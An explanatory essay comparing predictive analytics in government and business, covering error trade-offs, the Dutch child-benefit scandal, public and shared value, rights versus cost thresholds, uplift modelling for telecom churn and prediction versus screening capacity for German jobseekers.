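# Predictive analytics in government and in business: different aims, shared value and citizens' rights

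## How firms and public bodies use prediction, and what each is for

Predictive analytics uses past records to estimate an unknown or future fact about a person, place or case. A phone company estimates which customers will leave, a tax office estimates which returns understate income, and an employment agency estimates which jobseekers will still be out of work in a year. These organisations use much the same statistical methods, but they differ in their purposes, in who suffers when an estimate is wrong, and in what the law allows them to do with it.

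Much of this work draws on big data, meaning data sets too large, fast-changing or varied for ordinary databases. *Big-Data Applications in the Government Sector* (Kim, Trimi and Chung, 2014) describes it by the usual three properties: volume, velocity (the speed at which data arrive and need processing) and variety (tables, but also text, video and sensor readings). For citizens, linking records often matters more than the size of the data set. A town's welfare file would fit on a laptop, but it reveals far more about people once officials link it to tax, housing and employment records. Most of the government projects that Kim, Trimi and Chung reviewed were only marginally big data, since they shared ordinary structured databases of stored records.

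### From records to action

A hypothetical welfare agency wants to find overpaid claims. Its analysts start with records of several thousand old claims, including what the agency knew about each claimant at the time and what a caseworker found on checking. They choose a target, the quantity that the model will learn to predict, such as "the caseworker found an overpayment of more than 500 euros". The model, which may be a simple weighted sum or something far more elaborate, captures which features went together with that finding in the past. For each new claim it produces a risk score, in this case the estimated probability that a caseworker would find such an overpayment. The agency sets a threshold, and caseworkers investigate everyone who scores above it. A phone company's marketing department can follow the same steps to decide which customers to offer a discount, using contracts instead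 of claims.

An agency with staff for only 500 checks will often rank everybody and check the top 500 without considering where the threshold should be. Its screening capacity then sets the threshold.

Statistics settles only the middle of this process. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, compare it with the older way of making rules, in which officials debated which criteria should count and how much. With a trained model, the data determine the weights, and the debate shifts to the target, meaning what the model should predict. They see this as a gain because an explicit target is open to criticism, whereas it is hard to work out afterwards why American housing authorities, for example, have ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents. The drawback is that considerations such as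 what people need or deserve are left out unless someone can build them into the single quantity the model predicts.

Organisations also tend to pick a target they have data for. Police forces record arrests but have no full record of crimes, so they use arrests as a proxy for crime. In the best-known case, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict costs. Black patients cost less than other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from extra care. People usually describe this as a badly chosen proxy, but Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the managers simply wanted lower costs, in which case the target matched their aim and the aim was the problem. Analysts can fix a bad proxy, but changing the aim takes someone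 with authority over the organisation.

### Two ways of being wrong

A model generalises from groups, so it will misjudge some individuals. An insurer that charges more for red sports cars because they have more accidents will overcharge a careful and skilful driver who owns one. In the welfare example, every claim falls into one of four categories.

| | The claim contains an overpayment | The claim is correct |
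|---|---|---|
| **The agency checks** | True positive: the agency recovers money | False positive: an honest claimant goes through an investigation |
| **The agency does not check** | False negative: the overpayment continues | True negative: nothing happens |

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a person wrongly missed. If an agency lowers its threshold for flagging people, caseworkers catch more overpayments but also disturb more honest people. With the same model and data, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once.

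How much each kind of error matters depends on the action that follows. False negatives do the damage when the action is help, as when nobody calls a sick patient, while false positives can do severe damage when the action is an accusation. Yeung (2023), in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, recounts how the Dutch tax authorities began in 2013 to use a partly self-learning system to flag fraud in child benefits. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. Officials added to the harm by treating small administrative mistakes as fraud and demanding back everything the family had received.

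A system can do this without a predictive model. Yeung writes that almost half a million people in Australia received unlawful debt notices from a system that only matched records and relied on a mistaken assumption about how people's earnings are spread over time. Narayanan (2025) argues more generally in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague relationship with what happens to people, and that critics have to look at the organisation and the politics around it.

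### Profit, shared value and public value

Kim, Trimi and Chung first compared businesses and governments to find out whether governments could adopt applications that businesses had developed. In their account, a firm seeks profit for its stakeholders by building a competitive edge and satisfying customers. It is funded by revenue, and its decisions are mostly short-term and involve few people. A government seeks domestic tranquillity and sustainable development, and its mission includes securing basic rights and promoting general welfare and economic growth. It is funded by taxes, and its decisions take longer because officials, interest groups and ordinary citizens have to be consulted and brought to some agreement. The data also differ, since government records sit in separate departmental "silos" that officials need legal authority to open.

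Kim, Trimi and Chung remark that the missions of business and government reflect different goals and values but do not conflict. That seems right, but the conflict lies within government's own mission. They list both basic rights and general welfare among government's purposes, and a fraud-detection system can bring the two into conflict even when no firm is involved.

Kim, Trimi and Chung list transparency, citizen engagement, and better education and health care as government aims, alongside the prevention of fraud and crime. For *The use of public sector data analytics in the Netherlands*, van Veenstra, Grommé and Djafari (2020) searched the web for Dutch government applications in the winter of 2018–19 and found 74. Twenty served inspection and enforcement and seventeen served criminal investigation, together half the total, while fourteen tailored services to individuals. Within social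 services, ten of seventeen were for inspection and enforcement. Van Veenstra and colleagues warn that they cannot tell how representative the list is, and many of the projects were still experiments.

Porter and Kramer (2011), in *Creating Shared Value*, define shared value as policies and practices that make a company more competitive while improving economic and social conditions in the communities where it operates. By value they mean benefits relative to costs, and they say that shared value is not redistribution. They argue that fair trade mostly gives farmers a larger part of the same revenue, while shared value would increase the total through better growing techniques and stronger local suppliers. They cite early studies of cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire, where fair trade raised incomes by 10% to 20% and shared value investments raised them by more than 300%. One of their examples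 uses data: Thomson Reuters sold Indian farmers weather reports, crop prices and advice for 5 dollars a quarter, and early research suggested that the service had raised incomes for more than 60% of them.

By this standard, much commercial prediction creates no shared value. A discount that keeps a customer from moving to a rival may be good for the firm and pleasant for the customer, but it mostly moves money from one party to another. An activity that enriches the firm at its customers' expense falls outside the definition, which is no use in deciding whether to allow it.

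Public value is an older idea than shared value, and a different one despite the similar name. Mark Moore, who taught public managers at Harvard, set it out in the article *Public value as the focus of strategy* (1994) and a year later in a book. He reasoned that private managers have an excellent measure of whether they have produced something worthwhile, because they can see whether customers choose to pay more for it than it cost. Public managers have no equivalent measure. Moore found something useful in each of the substitutes (the legislature's mandate, professional standards, cost-benefit studies and the satisfaction of "customers"), but he left the final judgment to citizens and their representatives, acting through politics. Public value is what they collectively decide is worth producing with public money and authority.

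Critics took Moore's account of public value as an invitation to officials to decide what is good for the public. Alford and O'Flynn (2009), in *Making Sense of Public Value*, think this is a misreading, and quote Moore's statement that politics "remains the final arbiter of public value". They also point to his three tests for any public strategy: it must aim at something valuable, attract lasting political support as legitimate, and be something the organisation is able to carry out. A fraud-detection model could easily pass the feasibility test and still fail on legitimacy.

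### What changes when the state decides

Moore objected to calling citizens customers because government imposes obligations as well as providing services. He called people under these obligations "obligatees", and thought it absurd to measure a police department by the satisfaction of the people it arrests. The state's special resource is authority, which officials should use sparingly and fairly, leaving people a right to protest. He extended the point to welfare offices and schools, because the state also raises the money for them by compulsion. An earlier draft, *The Aim of Managerial Work in the Private and Public Sectors* (1993), describes a welfare commissioner's job as getting benefits to those who are eligible while avoiding fraud and waste, so both errors in the table are failures at that job.

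Unlike a shop's customers, people claiming benefits cannot go to a competitor. According to Barocas and colleagues, the law often requires government to have good reasons for its rules because it has a monopoly over some highly consequential decisions. Companies are often free to decide badly or even arbitrarily, on the theory that better-run competitors will push them out. The state also owes its citizens equal treatment, so two people alike in every relevant way should get the same decision, and someone who gets a different one may ask why.

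Firms and public bodies are not entirely distinct in these respects. Laws against discrimination and laws on personal data bind firms as well, and being able to go to another firm helps only if that firm decides differently. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not in itself a moral wrong but can become a moral concern in special circumstances, such as when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data. A person whom one lender turns away for no good reason can try another, but this is little help if all the lenders buy the same score.

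*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the question of whether a system should have power over people at all comes before the question of whether it uses that power evenly. A welfare agency that equalises its error rates between neighbourhoods has answered only the second question.

### A coupon and a welfare check

A shop sends a coupon that costs it 2 euros and earns it 20 euros if it works, meaning that it changes what the customer does (an effect known as uplift). If *p* is the probability that the coupon works, the shop gains 20*p* − 2 euros on average, which is positive when *p* is above 10%. A welfare agency spends 200 euros to check a claim and recovers 2,000 euros if the claim contains an overpayment. If *p* is now the probability of an overpayment, the agency gains 2,000*p* − 200 euros on average, so the threshold is again 10%.

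The shop and the agency do the same calculation. If 100 people each score exactly 10%, the shop spends 200 euros, earns 200, and gives 90 customers a coupon that makes no difference to them. The agency spends 20,000 euros, recovers 20,000, and investigates 90 people who have done nothing wrong. Its calculation leaves out the effect on those 90 people.

Suppose that a wrongful check costs the claimant 1,000 euros in delayed payments, lost working days and worry, and that the agency decides to count this. The average gain becomes

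2,000*p* − 200 − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 3,000*p* − 1,200,

and the threshold rises to (200 + 1,000) / (2,000 + 1,000) = 40%. In general, if acting costs *c*, success brings *B*, and a wrongly flagged person suffers harm *h*, the organisation should act when the probability exceeds (*c* + *h*) / (*B* + *h*). With *h* at zero this is the shop's rule.

The reasoning comes from decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the version that computer scientists use, with a cost for each of the four combinations of prediction and outcome. Elkan warns against measuring those costs from different starting points. An agency that counts the 2,000 euros as a gain when it finds an overpayment and as a loss when it misses one is counting the same money twice. It will arrive at a threshold of 1,200/5,000, or 24%, and will visit many more honest people.

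Another of Elkan's examples shows why firms often count harm to customers without being told to. He values the annoyance a bank causes by refusing a legitimate card payment at 20 dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, although the purchase is almost certainly honest. The bank counts the annoyance because annoyed customers leave. The welfare agency has no similar pressure to count the 1,000 euros, so somebody has to decide to include it and choose the figure without a market price as a guide. If Moore is right about who defines public value, that choice belongs to people who answer to voters, and an analyst should not make it alone.

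### Why a right is not a price

The formula can represent a right as a large value of *h*, since Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, but a big enough gain will outweigh any finite value. If the average overpayment were 20,000 euros instead of 2,000, the threshold in the example would fall from 40% to under 6%, with the harm to each honest claimant still counted in full. This kind of sum also lets gains to many people offset losses to a few, whether or not those few agree.

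A cost goes into the quantity that the agency maximises, while a right restricts the actions it may choose from. Suppose that adding nationality made the risk score slightly more accurate. The formula would give no reason to leave it out, since better information can only improve the result, but a right to equal treatment rules it out whatever the gain. The agency may recover less money as a result, and society accepts the loss. A claimant can also go to court over a right, whereas the agency sets its own figure for *h*. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, once each kind of error has a cost, the rule with the lowest total cost is always a single cutoff on the true probability, but people dispute whether to accept that framework.

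Few of the rights at stake in prediction are absolute. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but it allows the state to limit this right, which lawyers call an interference, if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being. Judges decide whether an interference is justified by assessing whether it is proportionate. It must serve a legitimate aim that no milder measure would achieve as well, and it must not restrict rights too much for what it achieves.

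This last requirement does, to some extent, bring back the weighing. But the weighing comes only after the other conditions have been met, however much money the agency might recover, and the state has to justify itself. For example, a claimant with a score of 60% is well over the 40% threshold, so under the formula the agency should investigate. If it sends an inspector to search the claimant's home when a letter asking for a missing payslip would have settled the matter, the visit fails the test of necessity, however accurate the score. A Dutch court applied this kind of reasoning in 2020 to the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

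In the European Union, the rule of purpose limitation binds both firms and public bodies. An organisation that collects personal data must say what it will use them for. It may later use them for something else only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a necessary and proportionate law allows it. People tell a hospital things they would not tell the tax office, and they might withhold them if every office could read the file.

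Purpose limitation conflicts with the main practical advice that Kim, Trimi and Chung gave to governments, which was to break down silos and join departmental data under a "control tower", with a specialised agency to analyse the result. Their examples include a South Korean network for managing welfare benefits, which was to analyse 385 types of data from 35 agencies. They acknowledge a "fine line" between prediction and citizens' privacy, yet describe American health-privacy laws chiefly as obstacles to analysis. More records do make better scores, but the rule rests on the idea that some of the barriers between departments are there for a reason. Van Veenstra and colleagues list "scope creep" among the legal worries about public data analytics, meaning that a technology drifts from its original use until it is no longer proportional. If a city builds a register to plan housing and officials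 later use its records to choose whom to investigate, the new use needs a new justification, even if nobody has added a record.

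## A phone company deciding which customers to keep

Mobile phone companies lose between 15% and 30% of their subscribers each year, a loss the industry calls churn. Many used to wait until a customer rang to cancel before offering a discount. Now they try to predict who is about to leave and offer the discount first.

The usual method is to rank customers by their predicted risk of leaving and send an offer to those with the highest scores. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) selects the 1,408 highest-scoring customers out of 7,043, of whom about 937 are leavers according to the data. It then assumes that an offer will keep a quarter of those leavers and that each is worth 850 dollars over the next year, and so estimates that the company would save about 199,000 dollars of revenue. If the offer persuaded nobody, the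 company would save no revenue and still have to pay for 1,408 offers.

### A helpful call that drove customers away

Making an offer can also be worse than making none. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a test of a campaign at a South American mobile operator, whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and topped it up when it ran out. Many topped up so often that a bigger plan would have been cheaper in each of the previous three months. Managers hoped that customers who were advised to switch would be grateful and stay.

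The researchers took 64,147 of these customers and randomly assigned 10,058 to a control group, which the company did not contact. The company phoned the other 54,089 and recommended one of its two largest plans, with 15 dollars of extra credit in each of the next three months for anyone who accepted. Over those three months, 6.4% of the control group left the company, compared with 10.0% of the customers it had phoned. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference of 3.6 percentage points is the effect of the campaign, or about 1,900 customers who would otherwise have stayed.

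Without a control group, the company could easily have missed this. Only 828 people accepted the recommendation, and 5.9% of them left, a slightly lower rate than in the control group. A manager who looked only at them would have reported a success. But people who accept a new plan probably meant to stay anyway, and the damage was among the 53,261 who said no.

Ascarza and her co-authors suggest two reasons. The first is that many customers stay out of inertia, and a call about changing plans may have prompted them to look at rivals too. Customers who refused the offer still changed plans on their own more often than the control group (8.2% against 6.5%), which supports this. The second is that the call drew attention to how much people had been overspending. The researchers could not see where departing customers went, so the first explanation is partly a guess. To check whether any contact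 would have had the same effect, they looked at another campaign by the same company, which sent text messages offering a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Customers who turned that down were not significantly more likely to leave than those who got no text.

The harm was very uneven. The researchers sorted customers by how much their monthly bills varied and how far they overspent their plan, then compared the extremes, with roughly 2,565 people in each group.

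| Customers' past bills | Left, no call | Left, after a call |
|---|---|---|
| Variable, little overspending | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| Variable, heavy overspending | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Steady, heavy overspending | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Steady, little overspending | 8.8% | 8.1% |

The drop in the last row is well within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the call did no harm there. The four groups differed in how they reacted to the call, but without one they left at much the same rate, so a model that predicted leaving would probably have rated them about the same.

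### Uplift and the profit rule

The company needed to estimate uplift, which for a retention offer is the probability that a customer stays if given the offer minus the probability that the same customer stays without it. *Stability-Aware Uplift Policy Selection for Customer Retention* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) uses the industry's names for four kinds of customer. "Sure things" stay with or without the offer, "lost causes" leave with or without it, "persuadables" stay only if they get it, and "sleeping dogs" leave only if they get it. A risk score cannot distinguish lost causes from persuadables, since both will leave without the offer.

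Nobody can observe uplift in a single person, because the same customer cannot both get the offer and not get it. A company therefore has to start with a trial that randomly selects which customers get the offer. One common method is to train one model on the customers who got it and another on those who did not. The estimated uplift for a new customer is the first model's predicted probability that the customer will stay minus the second's.

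The profit rule is the same sum as for the shop's coupon, with uplift as the probability. If keeping a customer is worth *V* and an offer costs *C*, the company's expected gain from making the offer is

gain = uplift × *V* − *C*.

Suppose *V* is 200 euros and *C* is 10 euros. One customer has a 60% risk of leaving, but the offer would reduce it by only 1 percentage point, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 200 − 10 = −8 euros. Another customer has a 20% risk, and the offer would reduce it by 8 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.08 × 200 − 10 = 6 euros. A company that ranked the two by risk would choose the first and lose money. With 1,000 customers of each kind, a budget of 10,000 euros would keep 10 extra customers if spent on the first kind and 80 if spent on the second.

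The formula does not include a customer's risk of leaving, but that risk limits the uplift, because an offer cannot save more customers than would have left. The break-even uplift here is 10/200, or 5 percentage points, so the company can ignore anyone whose risk is below 5%. Pacella and colleagues value a retained customer at 180 and put the cost of an offer at 15, so their break-even uplift is 8.3 points.

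*The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) separates the cost of contacting a customer, which the company always pays, from the cost of the discount, which it pays only if the customer stays. Suppose contact costs 1 euro and the discount 10. Of 100 customers with a 20% risk of leaving and 8 points of uplift, 88 stay and collect the discount, but 80 of them would have stayed without it. The company gains 1,600 euros from the other 8 and spends 980, including 800 on discounts for those 80, so the campaign is still worthwhile for the company.

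Customers also differ in value. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a method that ranks customers by how much an offer would add to profit after its cost, penalises prediction errors according to the money at stake, and chooses the size of the campaign. In two field experiments, campaigns designed this way were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models. Many firms use only part of this approach. *e-Profits* (2025) proposes judging churn models by profit, counting each customer's value and the cost of keeping them, but it still uses predicted risk to decide whom to contact.

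### Does targeting by response work better?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018), which draws on two randomised field experiments with more than 14,000 customers. A mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up, and a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices. Ascarza used the results to estimate how strongly each customer would respond, and found almost no connection between response and the risk of leaving. At the phone company, how recently customers had been active predicted whether they would leave but not whether the offer would work on them. Their mobile data use did predict whether it would work.

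According to the American Marketing Association, which gave the paper an award in 2023, choosing customers by response instead of by risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Ascarza's figure compares two campaigns, whereas the 2016 figure from the South American experiment compares a campaign with no campaign. Her summary for managers, the Harvard Business Review article *Research* (2021), puts the advantage at 5% and 8% for the two organisations on the same budget. Neither of Ascarza's figures gives the gain over no campaign, which would be larger if the campaign aimed at high-risk customers had itself helped, and smaller if it had backfired.

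Neither organisation ran the two campaigns side by side. In *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, a notice of an earlier award for the paper, Grewal describes the comparison as simulations on the two data sets. They give a fairly good estimate of what would have happened, because each organisation chose at random who got its offer.

Later work supports the main idea but makes the advantage look less dependable. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a randomised test at a subscription-based online retailer, which sent some customers messages meant to keep them. Targeting by uplift raised the retention rate by a relative 2.35% compared with targeting by a retention score, so a rate of 80% would rise to just under 82%. Here too, customers with very low retention scores reacted badly to the messages.

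*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022, revised December 2026) explains why results vary so much. A modest offer makes the most difference to people who are undecided. Someone with a 97% risk of leaving has usually decided, and someone with a 2% risk needs no offer. If most customers are well below an even chance of leaving, those with the highest risk are also the closest to undecided, so the old practice of targeting them may work quite well. It fails when most of the highest-risk customers are almost certain to leave, which is how Fernández-Loría and colleagues interpret Ascarza's experiments.

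Risk is also much easier to estimate than the effect of a nudge. In one example, the first person has a 20% chance of doing something and the second has a 10% chance, and a nudge changes the first person's chance by 3.7 points more than the second's. With equally noisy estimates, an analyst would rank the two wrongly 19% of the time by effect, but only 1% of the time by their original chances.

They tested this on an advertising experiment with 14 million users. When advertisers could reach only the top 1% of the ranking, choosing the users most likely to visit the site anyway brought 0.29 extra visits for every 1,000 users in the test population. Choosing those whose chance of visiting was closest to even brought 0.61 and required no experiment. Choosing by estimated response to the ads, using data on a million treated users, brought about 1.7. But when advertisers could reach half of all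 users, using estimated response brought no detectable gain, even with data on 8.3 million treated users. A firm that can afford only a few offers therefore has more reason to invest in uplift models than one that plans to contact half its customers.

Pacella and colleagues also found a practical problem with uplift models. When they retrained the models on different random splits of the data, the best-earning method often picked a noticeably different list of customers. Their customer records were real but didn't come from a retention experiment, so they simulated the responses. When they used monthly contracts as a stand-in for a retention offer, the conventional method earned more than the uplift models. This is weak evidence about real campaigns, but it suggests that uplift models are a poor substitute for running a retention experiment.

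### What a government can borrow

The control group is the most useful thing for a public body to borrow. If an employment office sends its riskiest jobseekers on a course and later counts how many found work, it can't tell whether the course helped, just as the phone company couldn't have judged its offer from the 828 accepters alone. The office needs to compare those jobseekers with similar people who were not offered the course. When there are too few places for everyone, a lottery among equally deserving applicants provides this comparison without reducing the number of people the office can help.

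Public campaigns can follow the same pattern as commercial ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues discuss an experiment by Susan Athey and others that nudged students to renew their financial aid. The nudge worked best on students with a middling chance of renewing. A simple model that adjusted students' predicted chances of renewing for the average effect of the nudge did better than a complex one that estimated an effect for each student.

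The profit rule is harder to apply in government. A firm may stop spending on customers it cannot persuade to stay, and usually should if it wants to make money. Aurélie Lemmens, who worked on *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, told the Rotterdam School of Management that a firm can do nothing to keep some of the customers who are likely to leave, and that others are worth a larger investment because they bring in more. A welfare office cannot choose whom to help this way, because people who are expensive to help or unlikely to respond may still be entitled to help, and some of its services exist for those in greatest need.

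The value *V* raises the same difficulty. Suppose one customer is worth 600 euros and another 150, and the offer costs 10. With an uplift of 2 points, the company expects to gain 2 euros by making the offer to the first customer (12 − 10). With an uplift of 6 points, it expects to lose 1 euro on the second (9 − 10). The company therefore helps the more valuable customer, even though the offer has only a third of the effect on them. A public body that weighted citizens by how much they pay in would break its duty to treat them equally, so it would have to replace *V* with some measure of need or benefit and defend that choice in public.

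### What the customer can do

The company bears most of the cost of its own mistakes. When the South American campaign went wrong, the company lost revenue, and the customers who left may have found a better deal. When it wastes a discount on a customer who would have stayed anyway, that customer saves a little money.

But the most profitable choice for the company can be bad for the customer. The campaign's advice was sound, judging by customers' past spending, yet the company would have made more money by not giving it to people with variable bills. Calling those who also overspent heavily reduced revenue by about 42 dollars per customer over three months. An uplift model trained on these results would mark them as sleeping dogs, and a company that maximised profit would leave them on plans that cost them too much. Such a campaign fails by the standard of shared value, although not every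 country legally requires phone companies to recommend their cheapest plan.

Competition gives customers a real option to leave. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* mentions that T-Mobile, an American operator, offered up to 650 dollars, worth about thirteen months of full service, to buy customers out of their contracts with its rival Verizon. A retention offer can take that option away, as the cheaper handset did with its 18-month commitment, so its real cost to the customer includes the better deals they have to pass up.

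In the European Union, customers can also stay and refuse the marketing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone may object at any time, without giving a reason, to a firm's use of their personal data for direct marketing. This includes profiling, so the company must stop scoring the customer for marketing and stop sending marketing offers. It may still use the data to run the service and send bills. Customers who object may miss a discount, but their contract continues. People need stronger protection when a score decides whether they get a loan or keep a job, because refusing the score could mean losing the loan or the job.

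## German jobseekers: finding the people most in need of help

An employment office can't give every new jobseeker hours of a caseworker's time, so it has to choose who gets that much help. In Germany, about 85% of spells of unemployment end within a year. The rest count as long-term unemployment, and the office would like to identify the people heading for it on the first day. A 1993 law requires American states to make predictions of this kind when they decide who gets extra job training, as *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) points out. German offices still rely on caseworkers' judgment, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), so the German system described here is a research exercise on real records.

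Ranking people by risk worked badly for the phone company, but it suits an employment office that wants to help those in greatest need first, even if the same course would help someone else more.

### The records and the measure

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used a 2% sample of German labour-market records, covering 1.8 million people between 1975 and 2017. From these they took 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, each with 80 pieces of information about the person, including age, past jobs and earlier benefits. They trained a model to predict the length of each spell in days, capped at 24 months. They used spells from 2010 and 2011 for training and spells from 2015 for testing. They left a gap because an office that began using a model in January 2015 could not yet have known how long the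 most recent spells would last.

Like any employment office's records, these include the effects of whatever help people got at the time, so someone who got back to work in five months because of a good course looks like a person who needed little help.

The researchers judged a system by the share of people in need whom the office screens. Screening means that a caseworker takes a closer look at someone and can offer support. If 150 of 1,000 new jobseekers will be out of work for more than a year, and the office screens 84 of them, the system's value is 84/150, or 56%. The measure does not depend on how many other people the office screens.

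### More caseworkers or a better model

Suppose the office can afford one improvement. It could hire caseworkers and screen more people, or it could pay for better data and a better model. To compare the two, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use the prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo introduced:

prediction-access ratio = gain from more screening capacity ÷ gain from better prediction.

When the ratio is above 1, the extra capacity does more good than the extra accuracy. The ratio depends on the size of the two increases, and the researchers usually compare equal ones, such as screening ten percentage points more of the population and explaining ten points more of the variation. The variation explained, or *R*², is 0% for a model that is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 100% for a perfect model.

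If people's outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves, there is a formula for the value of a system:

*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*α*), Φ⁻¹(*β*); *ρ*) / *β*.

Here *α* is the share of people the office can screen, *β* is the share in need, and *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is the square root of *R*². Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cutoff on the standard bell curve; for example, 20% becomes −0.84. Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated quantities both fall below their cutoffs, which here means that a person is both in need and on the office's list. Dividing this probability by *β* gives the share of people in need whom the office finds.

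Take 1,000 jobseekers, 200 of them in need. The office can screen 200, and its model explains 25% of the variation.

| | Screened | In need and found | Screened without need | Share of those in need found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 87 | 113 | 43.6% |
| Screening 30% instead of 20% | 300 | 115 | 185 | 57.6% |
| Explaining 35% instead of 25% | 200 | 98 | 102 | 49.1% |

Extra capacity adds 14.0 points and the better model adds 5.5, so the ratio is about 2.55.

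Costs come in afterwards. The office should expand its capacity if

cost of more capacity ÷ cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio,

and otherwise spend the money on prediction. If the better model would cost 1 million euros, the office should prefer more caseworkers as long as they cost less than about 2.55 million. The comparison assumes that the better model is there to buy. Ten more points of capacity are a matter of hiring, whereas nobody may know how to explain another ten points of how long people stay unemployed.

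### Why prediction matters most at the start and the end

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a first- and last-mile effort. If each improvement is one percentage point and, as before, 20% of people are in need and 20% are screened, their formula shows why.

| Variation explained now | Share found now | Gain from explaining one more point | Gain from screening one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
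| 0% | 20.0% | +4.1 | +1.0 |
| 25% | 43.6% | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| 99% | 94.4% | +5.6 | +2.1 |

An office with no information picks people at random and finds 20% of those in need. Even a very weak model improves on this a lot, because a model that explains 1% of the variation in the outcome has a correlation of 0.1 with it. When a model is nearly perfect, almost everyone in need whom it misses is just below the cutoff, so a small correction brings them in. With models between these extremes, people in need are spread down the whole list, and a slightly better model lifts only a few of them over the cutoff. One more percentage point of capacity lets the office reach the next ten people on the list, about three of whom are in need.

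Most real systems are in between. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that for small equal steps the ratio is at least 1 whenever the model explains 15% to 85% of the variation, 3% to 50% of the population is in need, and the office can screen no more people than are in need.

The ratio becomes very large when capacity is very small. An office that can screen only 1% of the population will find at most a twentieth of a group that makes up 20% of it, even with perfect predictions. Perdomo had already found the same pattern for a different goal, the total benefit from a programme. His ratio is the model's correlation divided by the share of people the programme can serve, so a correlation of 0.1 and room for 1% of the population give a ratio of 10.

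### What the German records showed

The German model explained 15% of the variation in the length of unemployment, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If the office screened 10% of new jobseekers, it would reach 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for more than a year, and if it screened 25%, it would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of them, it would have to screen about 40%, although only 15% of new jobseekers are in need.

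The bell-curve formula gives roughly 23% and 47% for the first two cases, so it understates what the model achieved. This is unsurprising, since most spells of unemployment are short and a few are very long. The broad pattern still held. Over a wide range, raising screening capacity by ten percentage points helped more than explaining ten more points of variation, and the difference was largest when the office could screen few people.

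The researchers also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree with only four levels of questions. It reduced the system's value by 1% to 8%, depending on screening capacity. An office could make up for that loss by screening somewhat more people, and it would have a model that fits on one sheet of paper and that a caseworker can explain to a jobseeker.

Better information may also be easy to collect. *Predicting Re-Employment* (Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024) compared a machine-learning model trained on official records with the answers of German jobseekers and their caseworkers, who were asked how likely the jobseekers were to find work within six months. The jobseekers' answers, and to a lesser extent the caseworkers', sometimes contained information that the model lacked.

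### When a wrong flag does harm

The measure ignores the 113 people in the example who are screened without needing it, because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening does them no harm. This is mostly right for an offer of help, since an unnecessary interview takes an hour and a jobseeker can turn down an unwanted course. The assumption weakens if the office can cut the benefits of anyone who refuses.

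It fails for fraud checks, and the advice can then reverse. Suppose the 1,000 people are benefit claimants, and the agency has overpaid 200 of them. As before, a justified check recovers 2,000 euros and a wrongful one does 1,000 euros of harm. If the agency raises its capacity from 200 checks to 300, it finds 28 more overpayments, worth 56,000 euros, but investigates 72 more honest people, causing 72,000 euros of harm. The change does more harm than good even before the agency pays its inspectors. If the agency improves its model instead, it finds 11 more overpayments and investigates 11 fewer honest people, a gain of 33,000 euros before the cost of the model.

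On these figures, and ignoring what the two improvements cost, better prediction is the better choice once a wrongful check does more than about a fifth as much harm as a justified check does good. The same city could therefore be right to spend its money on more caseworkers in the employment office and on better accuracy, or fewer checks, in the fraud department. Perdomo limits his own results to interventions that would benefit most people, such as vaccines or tutoring. They don't apply to something like an invasive medical examination, where good prediction also helps rule out the people it would hurt.

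### The case for better prediction

Many economists think that governments invest too little in prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that policy research concentrates on questions of cause and neglects questions of prediction, for which machine learning is well suited. They illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

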